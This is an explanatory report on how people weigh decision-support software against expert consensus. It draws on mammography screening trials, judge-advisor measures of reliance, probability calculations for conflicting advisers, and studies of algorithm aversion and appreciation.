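# Trust in machine recommendations and in human consensus: what people do when the two conflict

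## What does it mean to trust a recommendation by the right amount?

People who make important decisions at work often get advice from two sources. One is a decision-support system, which is software that recommends a judgement or an action to the person who makes the final decision. The other is expert consensus, the judgement shared by most of a group of qualified people, whether they reached it separately or by discussion. Doctors, forecasters, pilots and military officers work with both. Psychologists, engineers and medical researchers study when people follow each source, what they do when the two conflict, and how often they side with the correct one.

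Between April 2021 and June 2022, a Swedish breast cancer screening trial called ScreenTrustCAD examined 54,991 women. Two radiologists and an AI program read each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) and flagged any that looked suspicious. A panel of radiologists then discussed every flagged scan and decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. According to Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling*, the panel recalled 14.2% of the women whose scans a radiologist had flagged, but only 4.6% of those whom the program alone had flagged. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* describes a 55-year-old woman whom the panel recalled after only the program had flagged her scan. She had a 9-millimetre invasive tumour that had already spread to a lymph node.

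Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, found that among recalled women, cancer turned up more often after a flag from the program than after a flag from a radiologist. This suggests that the panel may have trusted the program too little, but doesn't establish it. The panel acted on only about one in 22 of the flags raised by the program alone. If it picked the most convincing ones, we would expect a high rate of cancer among them, however good or bad the rest were. The women it sent home had no biopsy, so the trial could not immediately count the cancers among them.

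Human consensus is not always independent of machine advice. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026), two radiologists read each scan without seeing the software's result. If either radiologist was concerned about a scan, or the software gave it a risk score of 10, they discussed it with a programme director. They could see the software's output at this meeting, so any consensus they reached was partly a response to it.

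### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The agent can be a machine or another person, so the definition also covers trust in a panel of colleagues. Reliance is how far, if at all, the person's decision then moves towards the advice. Researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it and reliance by observing what they do.

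In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a system shape a person's attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action only if circumstances allow. An operator who trusts an automatic controller may still work by hand because there is no time to engage it. People may also follow advice from a source they do not fully trust. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that people accept AI advice despite reservations about the system. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), how much participants said they relied on an AI system accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how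 often they followed it.

Trust also rests on different kinds of information. For machines, Lee and See list performance (what the system has done so far), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). The rough counterparts for people are ability, integrity and benevolence. A radiologist who has worked with her colleagues for years may know all three things about them, but know only a published accuracy figure for the program. Lee and See's review suggests that trust with a single basis tends to be more volatile than trust with several.

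### Calibration

The modern discussion of too much and too little trust starts with Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997), which calls overreliance on automation "misuse" and neglect or underuse of it "disuse". *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), a US Army Research Laboratory report, likewise starts from the observation that operators often underuse automated aids and often rely on them too much.

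Lee and See connect these errors to trust through calibration, a term they take from earlier work on automation. Calibration is the match between how much someone trusts a system and what the system can do. In this report's subject, the term also covers reliance and applies to human sources. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capability, and it tends to produce misuse. Lee and See use "distrust" for trust that falls short of that capability, which tends to produce disuse.

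A person can be well calibrated on average and still go wrong, so Lee and See add two properties. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. Someone has poor resolution if they trust a system that is right 60% of the time almost as much as one that is right 95% of the time. Specificity is how closely trust is matched to a particular function or moment. If a mammography program finds calcium deposits reliably but often misreads distorted tissue, a reader with high functional specificity relies on it for the deposits but checks its readings of the tissue. If a change of scanners makes the program less accurate, a reader with high temporal specificity becomes more careful in the weeks that follow.

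Judging a machine's recommendations case by case can help only if some of its errors are systematic. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish these from random errors, which have no pattern that a person could detect. If all the errors are random, the best policy is to always follow the machine if it is more accurate than the person on average, and never follow it if it is less accurate.

Calibrated trust can mean rejecting most of a system's advice, even when the system is good. Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse of automation to false alarms, which become more common when designers ignore how rare the condition is. Imagine 1,000 women, six of whom have cancer, and a program that flags all six along with 5% of the healthy women. That makes about 50 false alarms, so a given flag is right roughly one time in nine. A panel would be right to dismiss most of these flags after a careful look.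 The ScreenTrustCAD panel's 4.6% is therefore not enough on its own to show whether the panel was too sceptical.

### Four outcomes of a recommendation

When advice is either right or wrong and a person either follows it or doesn't, there are four possible outcomes. The table shows them for a hypothetical radiologist who classifies 100 difficult scans as cancer or no cancer, with advice from a system that is right on 80 of them.

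| | Advice right (80 scans) | Advice wrong (20 scans) |
|---|---|---|
| **Final answer matches the advice** | Right advice followed: 72 | Wrong advice followed: 11 |
| **Final answer differs from the advice** | Right advice rejected: 8 | Wrong advice rejected: 9 |

Researchers commonly call reliance appropriate when people agree with correct advice and disagree with wrong advice, though *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) notes that the literature has no settled definition. Agreeing with wrong advice is over-reliance (11 scans here), and disagreeing with correct advice is under-reliance (8 scans).

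Automation bias is a form of over-reliance that covers two kinds of error. An error of commission is following a machine's wrong advice, as when a program marks a harmless shadow as cancer and the radiologist orders a biopsy she would not otherwise have ordered. An error of omission is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. In one of Lee and See's examples, the cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation failed and the crew did not step in. Omissions fit into the table only if the absence of a warning counts as advice that nothing is wrong.

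Algorithm aversion means giving a machine's advice less weight than equally good advice from a person, and algorithm appreciation means giving it more. Both compare two sources, so no single cell of the table can show either. The radiologist who rejected correct advice on eight scans may be averse to machines, or she may be stubborn and reject the same advice from a colleague. Her eight rejections count as algorithm aversion only if she would have accepted that advice from a person.

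A clean test keeps the advice the same and changes only what people believe about its source. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) reports such a test, with an AI program as the first reader and a radiologist as the second. The second readers wrongly dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had flagged, seven when its role was disclosed and six when it was concealed. There was no sign that they dismissed the flags because a machine had made them, though 13 cases are too few to rule out a modest effect of the label. ScreenTrustCAD had no such control. The panel knew who or what had flagged each scan, and the scans flagged only by the program were by definition ones that both radiologists had passed, so the 14.2% and the 4.6% describe reactions to different scans as well as to different sources.

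The same person can also show both aversion to machines and automation bias. Someone who follows colleagues' recommendations 80% of the time and an equally accurate machine's 50% of the time is averse to the machine, but will still accept some of its wrong recommendations.

### Measuring how far people move

The table doesn't show what the radiologist would have decided without advice. She followed correct advice on 72 scans, but she might have read most of them correctly on her own. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong AI advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them. These figures don't separate people whom the advice misled from people who would have made the same mistake without it.

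The remedy is to record a person's answer before the advice arrives. In a judge-advisor experiment, a person (the judge) answers, sees advice, and answers again. Psychologists developed the method to study advice between people. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance on AI in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and found that 20 used a sequence of this kind. German screening centres have used a similar sequence outside the laboratory, with software that raised an alert when a radiologist had read a scan as normal but the software rated it highly suspicious. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) reports that radiologists saw 2,233 such alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

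For numerical answers, the usual measure is weight on advice:

**weight on advice = (second answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)**

Say a hospital planner expects 120 emergency patients tomorrow. A forecasting program predicts 160, and the planner revises the estimate to 130. The weight on advice is (130 − 120) ÷ (160 − 120) = 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25, so the planner has moved a quarter of the way toward the program's prediction. A weight of 0 means the planner kept the first estimate, 0.5 means the planner moved halfway, and 1 means the planner adopted the prediction. If the prediction equals the first estimate, the formula divides by zero and the case is excluded.

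Weight on advice measures influence, not accuracy. The planner should have moved further if 158 patients arrive and stayed put if 119 do, but the weight is the same in either case. An average can also mislead, since a group mean of 0.25 could come from everyone moving a quarter of the way or from one person in four adopting the advice while the others ignored it. The measure is even less informative when two advisers conflict. Suppose the program predicts 160, a panel of senior nurses predicts 80, and the planner stays at 120. The formula gives zero weight to both, although the planner may have taken both seriously and found that they cancelled out.

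For yes-or-no answers, Schemmer and colleagues propose two rates that do bring in the truth. Both leave out the cases where the first answer and the advice agreed, because there the final answer cannot reveal which of them the person relied on. The invented radiologist's 100 scans divide as follows once her first answers are known:

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Scans |
|---|---|---|---|
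| Wrong | Right | Right (she switched) | 12 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong (she held) | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Right (she held) | 9 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong (she switched) | 6 |
| Right | Right | Right | 60 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 5 |

The switch rate, which Schemmer and colleagues call relative AI reliance, is how often she changed to the right answer when she had been wrong and the advice was right: 12 ÷ (12 + 8) = 60%. The hold rate, which they call relative self-reliance, is how often she kept her answer when she had been right and the advice was wrong: 9 ÷ (9 + 6) = 60%.

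She scores quite differently on cruder measures. She followed 72 of 80 pieces of right advice, or 90%, but 60 of those only confirmed what she already thought. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) defines the agreement fraction as the share of final decisions that match the system's, and hers is 83%. She got 81 scans right with advice, up from 75 in her first answers and one more than the system's 80. Schemmer and colleagues consider reliance appropriate when the person with advice outperforms both the person alone and the machine alone, as she did.

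The two rates have to be read together. Someone who gives way at every disagreement scores 100% on switching and 0% on holding, someone who never gives way scores the reverse, and someone who tosses a coin scores about 50% on each. None of them is telling good advice from bad, and in each case the two scores add up to about 100%. Only a higher sum, such as the radiologist's 120%, is a sign of discernment.

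Real participants can do much worse. Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people recruited online judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each saw 16 reviews, chosen so that the AI's advice was wrong on half of them. Without explanations of the advice, the switch rate was 29.59% and the hold rate 71.87%. People therefore abandoned a right answer for wrong advice 28.13% of the time, almost as often as they abandoned a wrong answer for right advice. Their accuracy fell from 55.50% to 53.94%. Schemmer and colleagues read the hold rate as evidence that people recognised wrong advice to a high degree, which seems too generous. When the words that had driven the AI's verdict were highlighted, the switch rate rose to 38.87% and the hold rate was about 69%, which suggests a slight ability to tell right advice from wrong.

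These participants were amateurs doing an unfamiliar task with small stakes, which is typical. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers. Both rates are often hard to measure for professionals, because calculating them requires knowing which side was right in every disagreement. A screening panel, for example, seldom learns promptly whether it was right to send a woman home.

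## How much weight should each side get when a machine and a group of experts disagree?

People can use the switch and hold rates to judge a decision only once they know which side was right. A doctor or forecaster whose colleagues disagree with a machine has to choose before then. At best, she knows how often each source has been right in the past and how it reached its answer. She can use probability theory to work out from this how much weight to give each side.

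### The odds calculation

Suppose the two answers to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a tumour is malignant, are equally likely before anyone gives an opinion. A source that is right with probability p, whichever answer is true, multiplies the odds on its answer by p ÷ (1 − p), because it gives that answer with probability p when the answer is true and 1 − p when it is false. A source that is right 65% of the time multiplies the odds by 0.65 ÷ 0.35, or about 1.86, and one that is right 85% of the time multiplies them by about 5.67. A coin toss multiplies them by 1, which leaves them unchanged.

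Now suppose that three experts, each right 65% of the time, call the tumour malignant, and a machine that is right 85% of the time calls it benign. If all four err independently, the odds that the experts are right are:

**(1.857 × 1.857 × 1.857) ÷ 5.667 = 6.40 ÷ 5.67 = 1.13 to 1**

That is a probability of 1.13 ÷ 2.13, or 53%. Counting cases gives the same result. In 10,000 cases, we expect all three experts to be right and the machine wrong about 412 times, and the machine to be right and all three experts wrong about 364 times. The experts are therefore right in 412 of the 776 cases where they unanimously oppose the machine.

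The result changes if the three experts always make the same mistakes. The second and third opinions then add no information, and the odds that the experts are right fall to 1.857 ÷ 5.667, or 0.33 to 1. The machine is now about 75% likely to be right, although each source is as accurate as before.

Real panels fall between these extremes. Suppose that in some share of cases the three experts all adopt a single answer, which is right 65% of the time, and that they judge separately in the rest.

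| Share of cases in which the experts adopt a single answer | Chance that they are right when they unanimously oppose the machine |
|---|---|
| 0% | 53% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 50% | 29% |
| 100% | 25% |

The machine and the unanimous experts deserve equal weight if the experts give one shared answer, instead of judging independently, in only about 2% of cases. Three independent experts are all wrong only 4.3% of the time, so even a few shared mistakes make their agreement much less trustworthy.

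A split panel is also much weaker evidence than it looks. If one of three independent experts sides with the machine, her opinion cancels out one of the other two, so the majority counts only as much as a single expert and its chance of being right is again 25%.

Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, express the same rule as a vote. When voters err independently and both answers start out equally likely, the most accurate procedure gives each voter a weight proportional to log(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is that voter's probability of being right. The machine in the example then has the weight of 2.8 experts. In one of their own examples, two members of a group are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. Letting one of the best members decide gives 90% accuracy and a simple majority gives 87.7%, but a suitably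 weighted vote gives 92.7%. In the weighted vote, the two strong members decide when they agree and the other three break the tie when they don't, so less accurate members can still improve the group's accuracy. Shapley and Grofman suggest treating voters whose errors are correlated as one bloc, weighted by its overall accuracy.

Few people do this arithmetic at work, and researchers can compare it with the weights that people's actual choices imply.

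### Why experts make the same mistakes

The classic argument for trusting a majority is the jury theorem, published in 1785 by the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet. If voters judge independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the group grows. A majority of three experts who are each right 65% of the time is right 72% of the time. With eleven such experts, the figure is 85%, the same as the machine's accuracy.

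The theorem depends heavily on the voters' independence, and keeping them apart does not guarantee it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* points out that common causes can make people err together even if none of them influences another. Radiologists who read the same blurred scan in separate rooms may all miss the same tumour. They may also have learned from the same textbooks to discount a faint pattern. Heat or noise can also impair everyone's judgement at once.

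Discussion creates a different kind of dependence. Members share what they know, so each has more information to judge from, but more of it is the same information. A consensus reached by discussion may therefore be more accurate than its members were separately, yet deserve less weight than the same number of independent opinions. Deference to a senior member can be worse. In one standard model, each of the others copies an opinion leader's judgement with some probability. If a panel's juniors always copy the consultant who speaks first, the panel is only as accurate as the consultant.

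A later version of the theorem allows for misleading evidence. In that version, adding voters still helps, but the majority's accuracy levels off below 100%. If scans mislead most readers in one case out of ten, the majority will be right at most 90% of the time, however many readers there are.

### Counting heads in the philosophy of disagreement

Philosophers disagree about what a person should do on learning that a peer, someone equally well placed to judge a question, has reached a different answer. On conciliatory views she should move toward the peer's answer even if her own reasoning was sound, while on steadfast views she may keep her answer if she reasoned correctly. Lackey (2010), in *What should we do when we disagree?*, argues that steadfast views have trouble explaining why a large crowd of independent dissenters should eventually change her mind, and that conciliatory views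 give one dissenter too much weight when many other peers agree with her. Lackey proposes that the right amount of revision depends on how well justified the person's initial confidence was. For an outsider who has only the opinions to go on, the odds calculation avoids both problems. Each independent opinion multiplies the odds by the same factor, so one dissenter barely changes a well-supported view but twenty can overturn it.

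Adam Elga and Thomas Kelly disagree about peer disagreement, but both hold that further opinions count only to the extent that they are independent. Elga called this point "completely uncontroversial". Lackey disputed it in 2013, arguing that a person who adopts a colleague's view adds support for it if they first checked the view or vetted the colleague.

Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, grants much of this but keeps the principle. His test is whether an observer could have been certain in advance that the second person would agree with the first. Suppose Beth and Chad are each right five times out of six. If they work independently and agree, their answer is about 96% likely to be right, but if Chad blindly copies Beth, it stays at 83%. Barnett also considers a Chad who copies Beth but catches half of her mistakes. If he never changes her right answers, a shared answer is about 91% likely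 to be right. A second reader who sees the first reader's verdict is in much the same position, so the value of her agreement depends on how often she would have objected to a mistake.

One of Barnett's imaginary cases comes close to a conflict between a consensus and a machine. Millions of people judge a chicken's sex by its strut, using a rule that is right 90% of the time and that nobody misapplies. Dawn alone uses a different rule, based on head movements, that is also right 90% of the time. If everyone else says the chicken is male and Dawn says it is female, the two answers are equally likely to be right. Although the millions didn't copy one another, their agreement counts as only one opinion, because anyone who knew their rule could have predicted it.

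David Christensen distinguishes accuracy peers, who are equally likely to be right, from rationality peers, who are equally likely to reason well. The distinction helps in deciding whether to count a machine's recommendation at all. A student who regularly makes two errors that cancel out may score as well as one who solves the problems properly. If a program's accuracy is known for cases like the one at hand, that is enough for the odds calculation, even if the program does not really reason about the patient, as doctors sometimes object. How the program works matters when the cases change, just as the student's two errors may stop cancelling on different problems.

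### Is the machine an independent voice?

In the worked example, the machine's errors were independent of the experts'. In practice they often are not, because developers train many medical systems on doctors' labels. De-Arteaga, Chouldechova and Dubrawski (2022), in *Doubting AI Predictions*, describe how this training reduces a range of expert views to a single recommendation. In their data, six physicians independently rated the quality of 98 colposcopies (magnified images of the cervix). The physicians were not unanimous on 66% of the images, yet a model trained on their pooled ratings gives one answer for each. A user who sees only that answer cannot tell whether the physicians agreed about images of that kind.

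A machine trained on many experts' labels may be more accurate than any one of them, because training can average out their individual mistakes, but it will tend to repeat the mistakes they shared. If every radiologist who labelled the training scans overlooked the same pattern, the software learns to miss it too. Testing it against more labels of the same kind won't expose the problem, because the test measures only its agreement with radiologists. When the software agrees with a panel of doctors with similar training, treating its output as an independent opinion counts the same evidence twice. When it disagrees with them and its accuracy score came from such labels, it deserves less weight than the score suggests.

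The overlap between human and machine errors varies a good deal with the task. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared panels of three human raters with language models on judgements about AI safety. The panels' plurality answers were right 62.5% of the time and the AI's answers 65.3%, but the two were often right on different items. The correlation between errors was 0.41 for people and models and 0.60 for two models from different companies, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. A person who always knew which source to believe would have scored 78% to 79%.

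The overlap was smaller still in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), which compared a pair of fine-tuned language models with the majority vote of 48 experts on 89 management research pitches. Both sides were right on 24 pitches and both were wrong on 20. Only the models were right on 32, and only the experts on 13. If the errors had been unrelated, both sides would have been wrong on about 19 pitches, close to the actual 20. The models' errors were thus nearly independent of the experts', and the models were also more accurate. When only one side was right, it was the models 71% of the time.

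Forecasting looks less favourable. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that people's errors and language models' errors were positively correlated, and quite strongly on ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events. Prompting the models to be contrarian, to correct for human errors or to use different information did not reliably remove the correlation. When errors are this correlated, agreement between a forecaster and a model is weaker evidence that they are right than their separate track records suggest.

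A group of machines needs the same scrutiny as a panel of doctors. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) found that repeated runs of one model were nearly identical, and that different models still shared many errors. If five runs of one model all contradict a doctor, they should therefore count as roughly one objection.

### The record on accuracy

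The calculation needs a value of p for each side, and for much of the past 70 years the evidence on this came from psychology. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' judgement with simple statistical formulas that predicted an outcome from facts about a patient or prisoner. The formulas were at least as accurate as the clinicians in 19 of 20 studies. William Grove and colleagues (2000) extended the comparison to 136 studies and found that mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. Meehl later wrote, in a summary quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, that no more than 5% of those studies favoured the clinician's informal judgement.

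These studies are good evidence of how one person compares with a formula, but weaker evidence of how a group does, because pooling several clinicians' judgements removes some of the individual inconsistency that a formula avoids. The formulas' average advantage of 10% is also small enough for a few independent experts to outweigh. In the worked example, the machine was 20 percentage points more accurate than each expert, but three experts together narrowly outweighed it.

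Forecasting provides some of the best recent comparisons with groups, because the questions resolve and everyone gets a score. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly pits a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports the bot team's score relative to the professionals, where zero means a tie and a negative number means that the professionals did better:

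| Season | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap was far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). It therefore gives no reason to favour either team in a conflict, though it does not prove they were equally good. The professionals had a clear lead a year earlier, in 2025, so anyone still relying on those results would give the bots too little weight.

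People did better in the individual rankings. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places. Combining all 274 bots into one team did not help the machines either, as the team scored −12.08. Condorcet's theorem assumes equally accurate voters, and adding weak ones can make a group less accurate.

Other forecasting results from 2026 are similar. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported in September that AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest with hundreds of entrants that no AI had won before. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI with people chosen for their outstanding forecasting records, but the human scores date from 2024 and the margins of error overlap.

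Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that an AI anchored to prediction-market prices will follow them even when the market overreacts to news. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, and its remark that Metaculus professionals lead "by a large margin" no longer fits Wilson's figures for 2026. But its point about markets is still good, because a market price is itself a consensus, and a forecast built on it partly reflects the crowd's opinion. Someone who consults both the market and the machine may therefore count the crowd's opinion twice.

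### When to override the machine

A track record covers a class of cases, and the case at hand may be unusual. Meehl gave the standard example, in which an equation predicts a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but a doctor then mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would then disregard the equation's prediction.

The broken leg is a good reason to override because the equation leaves it out, anyone can verify it, and its effect is hardly in doubt. A radiologist has a similar reason if she knows that a patient had surgery exactly where the software has marked a distortion, and the software has no access to the patient's history. But her feeling that the mark "looks harmless" comes from the same image the software analysed, so it is one more fallible opinion and should get as much weight as her record on such images supports.

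The usual reply, made by Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), is that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions and make more wrong corrections than right ones. Suppose a machine is right on 85 of 100 cases and an expert overrides it on 20. If she picks them at random, she can expect to fix three errors and spoil 17 correct answers, which cuts accuracy from 85% to 71%. To break even, her 20 overrides must include ten of the machine's 15 errors. When both kinds of mistake are equally serious, overriding helps only if the machine is wrong in more than half of the overridden cases.

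This argument supports making few exceptions, but not banning them. It also applies to people who override a consensus of colleagues because of a fact they believe only they have noticed.

Changed conditions, such as a switch to new scanners, are another reason to depart from the machine's record, and they can affect every case at once. A new kind of question can have the same effect. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. About a year earlier, though, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how a certain winner would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Even within one test, accuracy can depend on the topic. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, a relatively large share of the items on deceptive AI were ones people got right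 and the model got wrong, while the reverse was common on items about bias and fairness. It is therefore best to estimate p from cases of the same kind, although narrower categories leave fewer past cases to use. Human experts also lose accuracy when conditions change, so novelty alone is not a reason to give them more weight.

When one error is much worse than the other, it can be right to act against the likelier answer. In the imaginary screening program described earlier, flags are right roughly 11% of the time. Suppose a radiologist who catches 80% of cancers and clears 95% of healthy women sees nothing wrong on a flagged scan. If her errors are independent of the program's, the chance of cancer falls to about 2.5%, so the radiologist is almost certainly right. But if missing a cancer is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary recall, recalling the woman is worthwhile whenever the chance of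 cancer exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%. The panel should therefore recall her, even though the program is probably wrong.

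## Do people give more weight to an algorithm or to a group of people?

When lay people answer questions that have a right answer, they usually shift their answers somewhat further towards advice labelled as coming from an algorithm than towards the same advice labelled as coming from people like themselves. There is less evidence on professionals and on groups of experts, and it is more mixed. In these experiments, people see the two sources separately or in turn, so nobody has to choose between a machine and a group that contradict each other.

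### Aversion after errors, appreciation before them

Two papers with apparently contradictory titles started much of this research. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies in which people chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's. In the first, 361 people in a university laboratory used application data to forecast how well MBA students had done. One group saw the model's forecasts for 15 students alongside the actual results. Another made its own forecasts and saw the results, a third did both, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their cash bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for ten new students.

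People who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to bet on it, although human forecasts about the MBA students had 15% to 29% more error than the model's. The effect also appeared when people ranked US states by airline passengers, where human error was 90% to 97% larger than the model's. Across the five studies, people who saw both forecasters at work were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them saw it do better. Watching a person make mistakes did not significantly reduce the tendency to choose the person.

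Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable. In the largest study, people who had not yet seen any forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only six. They also expected a person to get about 17 exactly right, and people got two. The mistake was to switch from the model to human forecasts, which were even less accurate.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, measured how much weight people gave to advice, without telling them how accurate it had been. Three of their experiments compared an algorithm with a group. The advice was always the average of earlier participants' answers, and only the label ("algorithm" or "group") differed.

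| Task | People whose answers made up the average | Weight when labelled as an algorithm | Weight when labelled as people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 415 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Forecast a song's chart position | 275 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predict how someone would rate a potential date | 48 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Taking an average is a simple algorithm, so both labels were true. In the first task, people were even told that the algorithm used past participants' estimates. The same crowd judgement still had more influence when it was called an algorithm. When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the dating experiment, the researchers on average wrongly predicted that people would prefer the human advice.

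The findings conflict less than the titles suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that in Dietvorst's control groups, who had seen no forecasts, people either preferred the model or were indifferent. Logg's result is about people's initial attitude to a model, and Dietvorst's is about how that attitude changes after they see the model err. Hospital staff, for example, might be receptive to a new program at first and become wary after they see it make a mistake.

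### Compared with whom?

People's choices also depend on whose judgement the algorithm is compared with. Logg and colleagues borrowed Dietvorst's airline task and asked 403 people, before they had seen any forecasts, whose answer should determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's answer, 88% chose the algorithm, but only 66% chose it over their own answer. Bogert (2021), in *Essays on the Human Propensity to Rely on Algorithms*, argues that much of the best-known research is flawed because it compares algorithms with participants' own judgement, in which people are overconfident, and people discount advice from anyone.

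Overconfidence doesn't explain all of Dietvorst's result. In the last of the five studies, people chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, and those who had seen the model perform were still less likely to choose the model than those who hadn't.

People can prefer algorithms and still trust them too little. In a further experiment with 671 people, Logg and colleagues described the advice either as one randomly chosen person's estimate or as an algorithm's, based on the estimates of 314 people. On average, participants gave the person's estimate a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's a weight of 0.34. A single peer's estimate should get a weight of about 0.5, since two equally good guesses should count equally, and the combined judgement of 314 people should get nearly 1. Participants therefore underweighted the algorithm's estimate by much more than the single person's.

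### An algorithm against a crowd of 5,000

Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, compared reliance on an algorithm with reliance on other people, rather than with reliance on oneself. They ran three preregistered experiments (with hypotheses recorded in advance) on a total of 1,500 participants. Each participant estimated how many people were in a photograph, saw advice, and estimated again. A label attributed the advice to either "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or "the average guess of 5000 other people", with no further description.

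In the first experiment, each person saw advice labeled as coming from either an algorithm or a crowd, and the advice was always the true count. Weight on advice was about 0.11 higher with the algorithm label than with the crowd label (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.16). For someone who first guessed 200 and was advised 300, the second guess would be about 11 people closer to the advice with the algorithm label. This difference in weight was about 0.04 larger on hard photographs.

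In the second experiment, 514 people saw both labels in turn, on five photographs each. The average gap shrank to 0.07 and came mainly from the hard photographs. On easy ones it was about 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. The extra weight for the algorithm on hard photographs was again about 0.04, as in the third experiment. Bogert and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies found either no effect of difficulty or the opposite effect. Their three results agree closely, but all come from counting people in photographs.

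The third experiment added bad advice. On half the questions, the advice was twice the true count. People gave this bad advice less weight than good advice, by about 0.11 when it was labelled as the crowd's and by more than 0.14 when it was labelled as the algorithm's. But they gave the algorithm's good advice about 0.06 more weight than the crowd's, so even its bad advice seems to have moved them slightly further than the crowd's bad advice did.

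The crowd in these experiments was unspecified other people, not experts. People who rank an algorithm above 5,000 strangers might still rank it below five radiologists. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to that comparison. Lay people checked X-rays for broken bones and agreed or disagreed with advice about each one. In the first experiment, with 46 people, the advice was labelled as coming either from AI or from the majority of another group of participants. In the second, with another 46, it was labelled as coming from AI or from trained radiologists.

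The label had no detectable effect on agreement when the group were fellow participants. When the group were radiologists, people agreed slightly more with them than with AI, but only when the advice correctly described a bone as unbroken (92% of the time, compared with 88% for AI). In both experiments people took longer to respond to AI advice, by 90 and 47 thousandths of a second on average. van Maanen and colleagues call this algorithm aversion and attribute it to caution, since their model of the response times suggests that people generally wanted more evidence before deciding about AI advice. But only the small difference in agreement in the second experiment suggests that people gave AI advice less weight, since they could take longer over advice and still give it the same weight. Participants also gave no answer of their own before the advice arrived, so the agreement rates don't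 show how much it changed their answers.

### The kind of task

Counting people has an objectively right answer, but many other tasks seem to call for taste or feeling. In *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, Castelo, Lehmann and Bos (2019) found that people trust and use algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective. Their evidence came from four online laboratory studies with more than 1,400 participants and two field studies with more than 56,000. In *Let the Machine Decide* (2019), Castelo and colleagues suggest that consumers expect algorithms to be less effective at tasks that people approach with intuition or emotion.

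People's trust in an algorithm depends on how the task appears to them, and this can change. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, a summary of the research, describes a test of two Facebook advertisements for dating advice from an algorithm. One only mentioned the algorithm, while the other added that objective, quantifiable data is the best basis for choosing whom to date. People were more likely to click on the second.

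In Logg's dating experiment, people preferred the algorithm even on romantic attraction, which seems to contradict this. But they were predicting a stranger's ratings, which had no bearing on their own love lives, and the human alternative was 48 other strangers who didn't know the couple. Choosing between an algorithm and a friend's advice about one's own partner would be very different.

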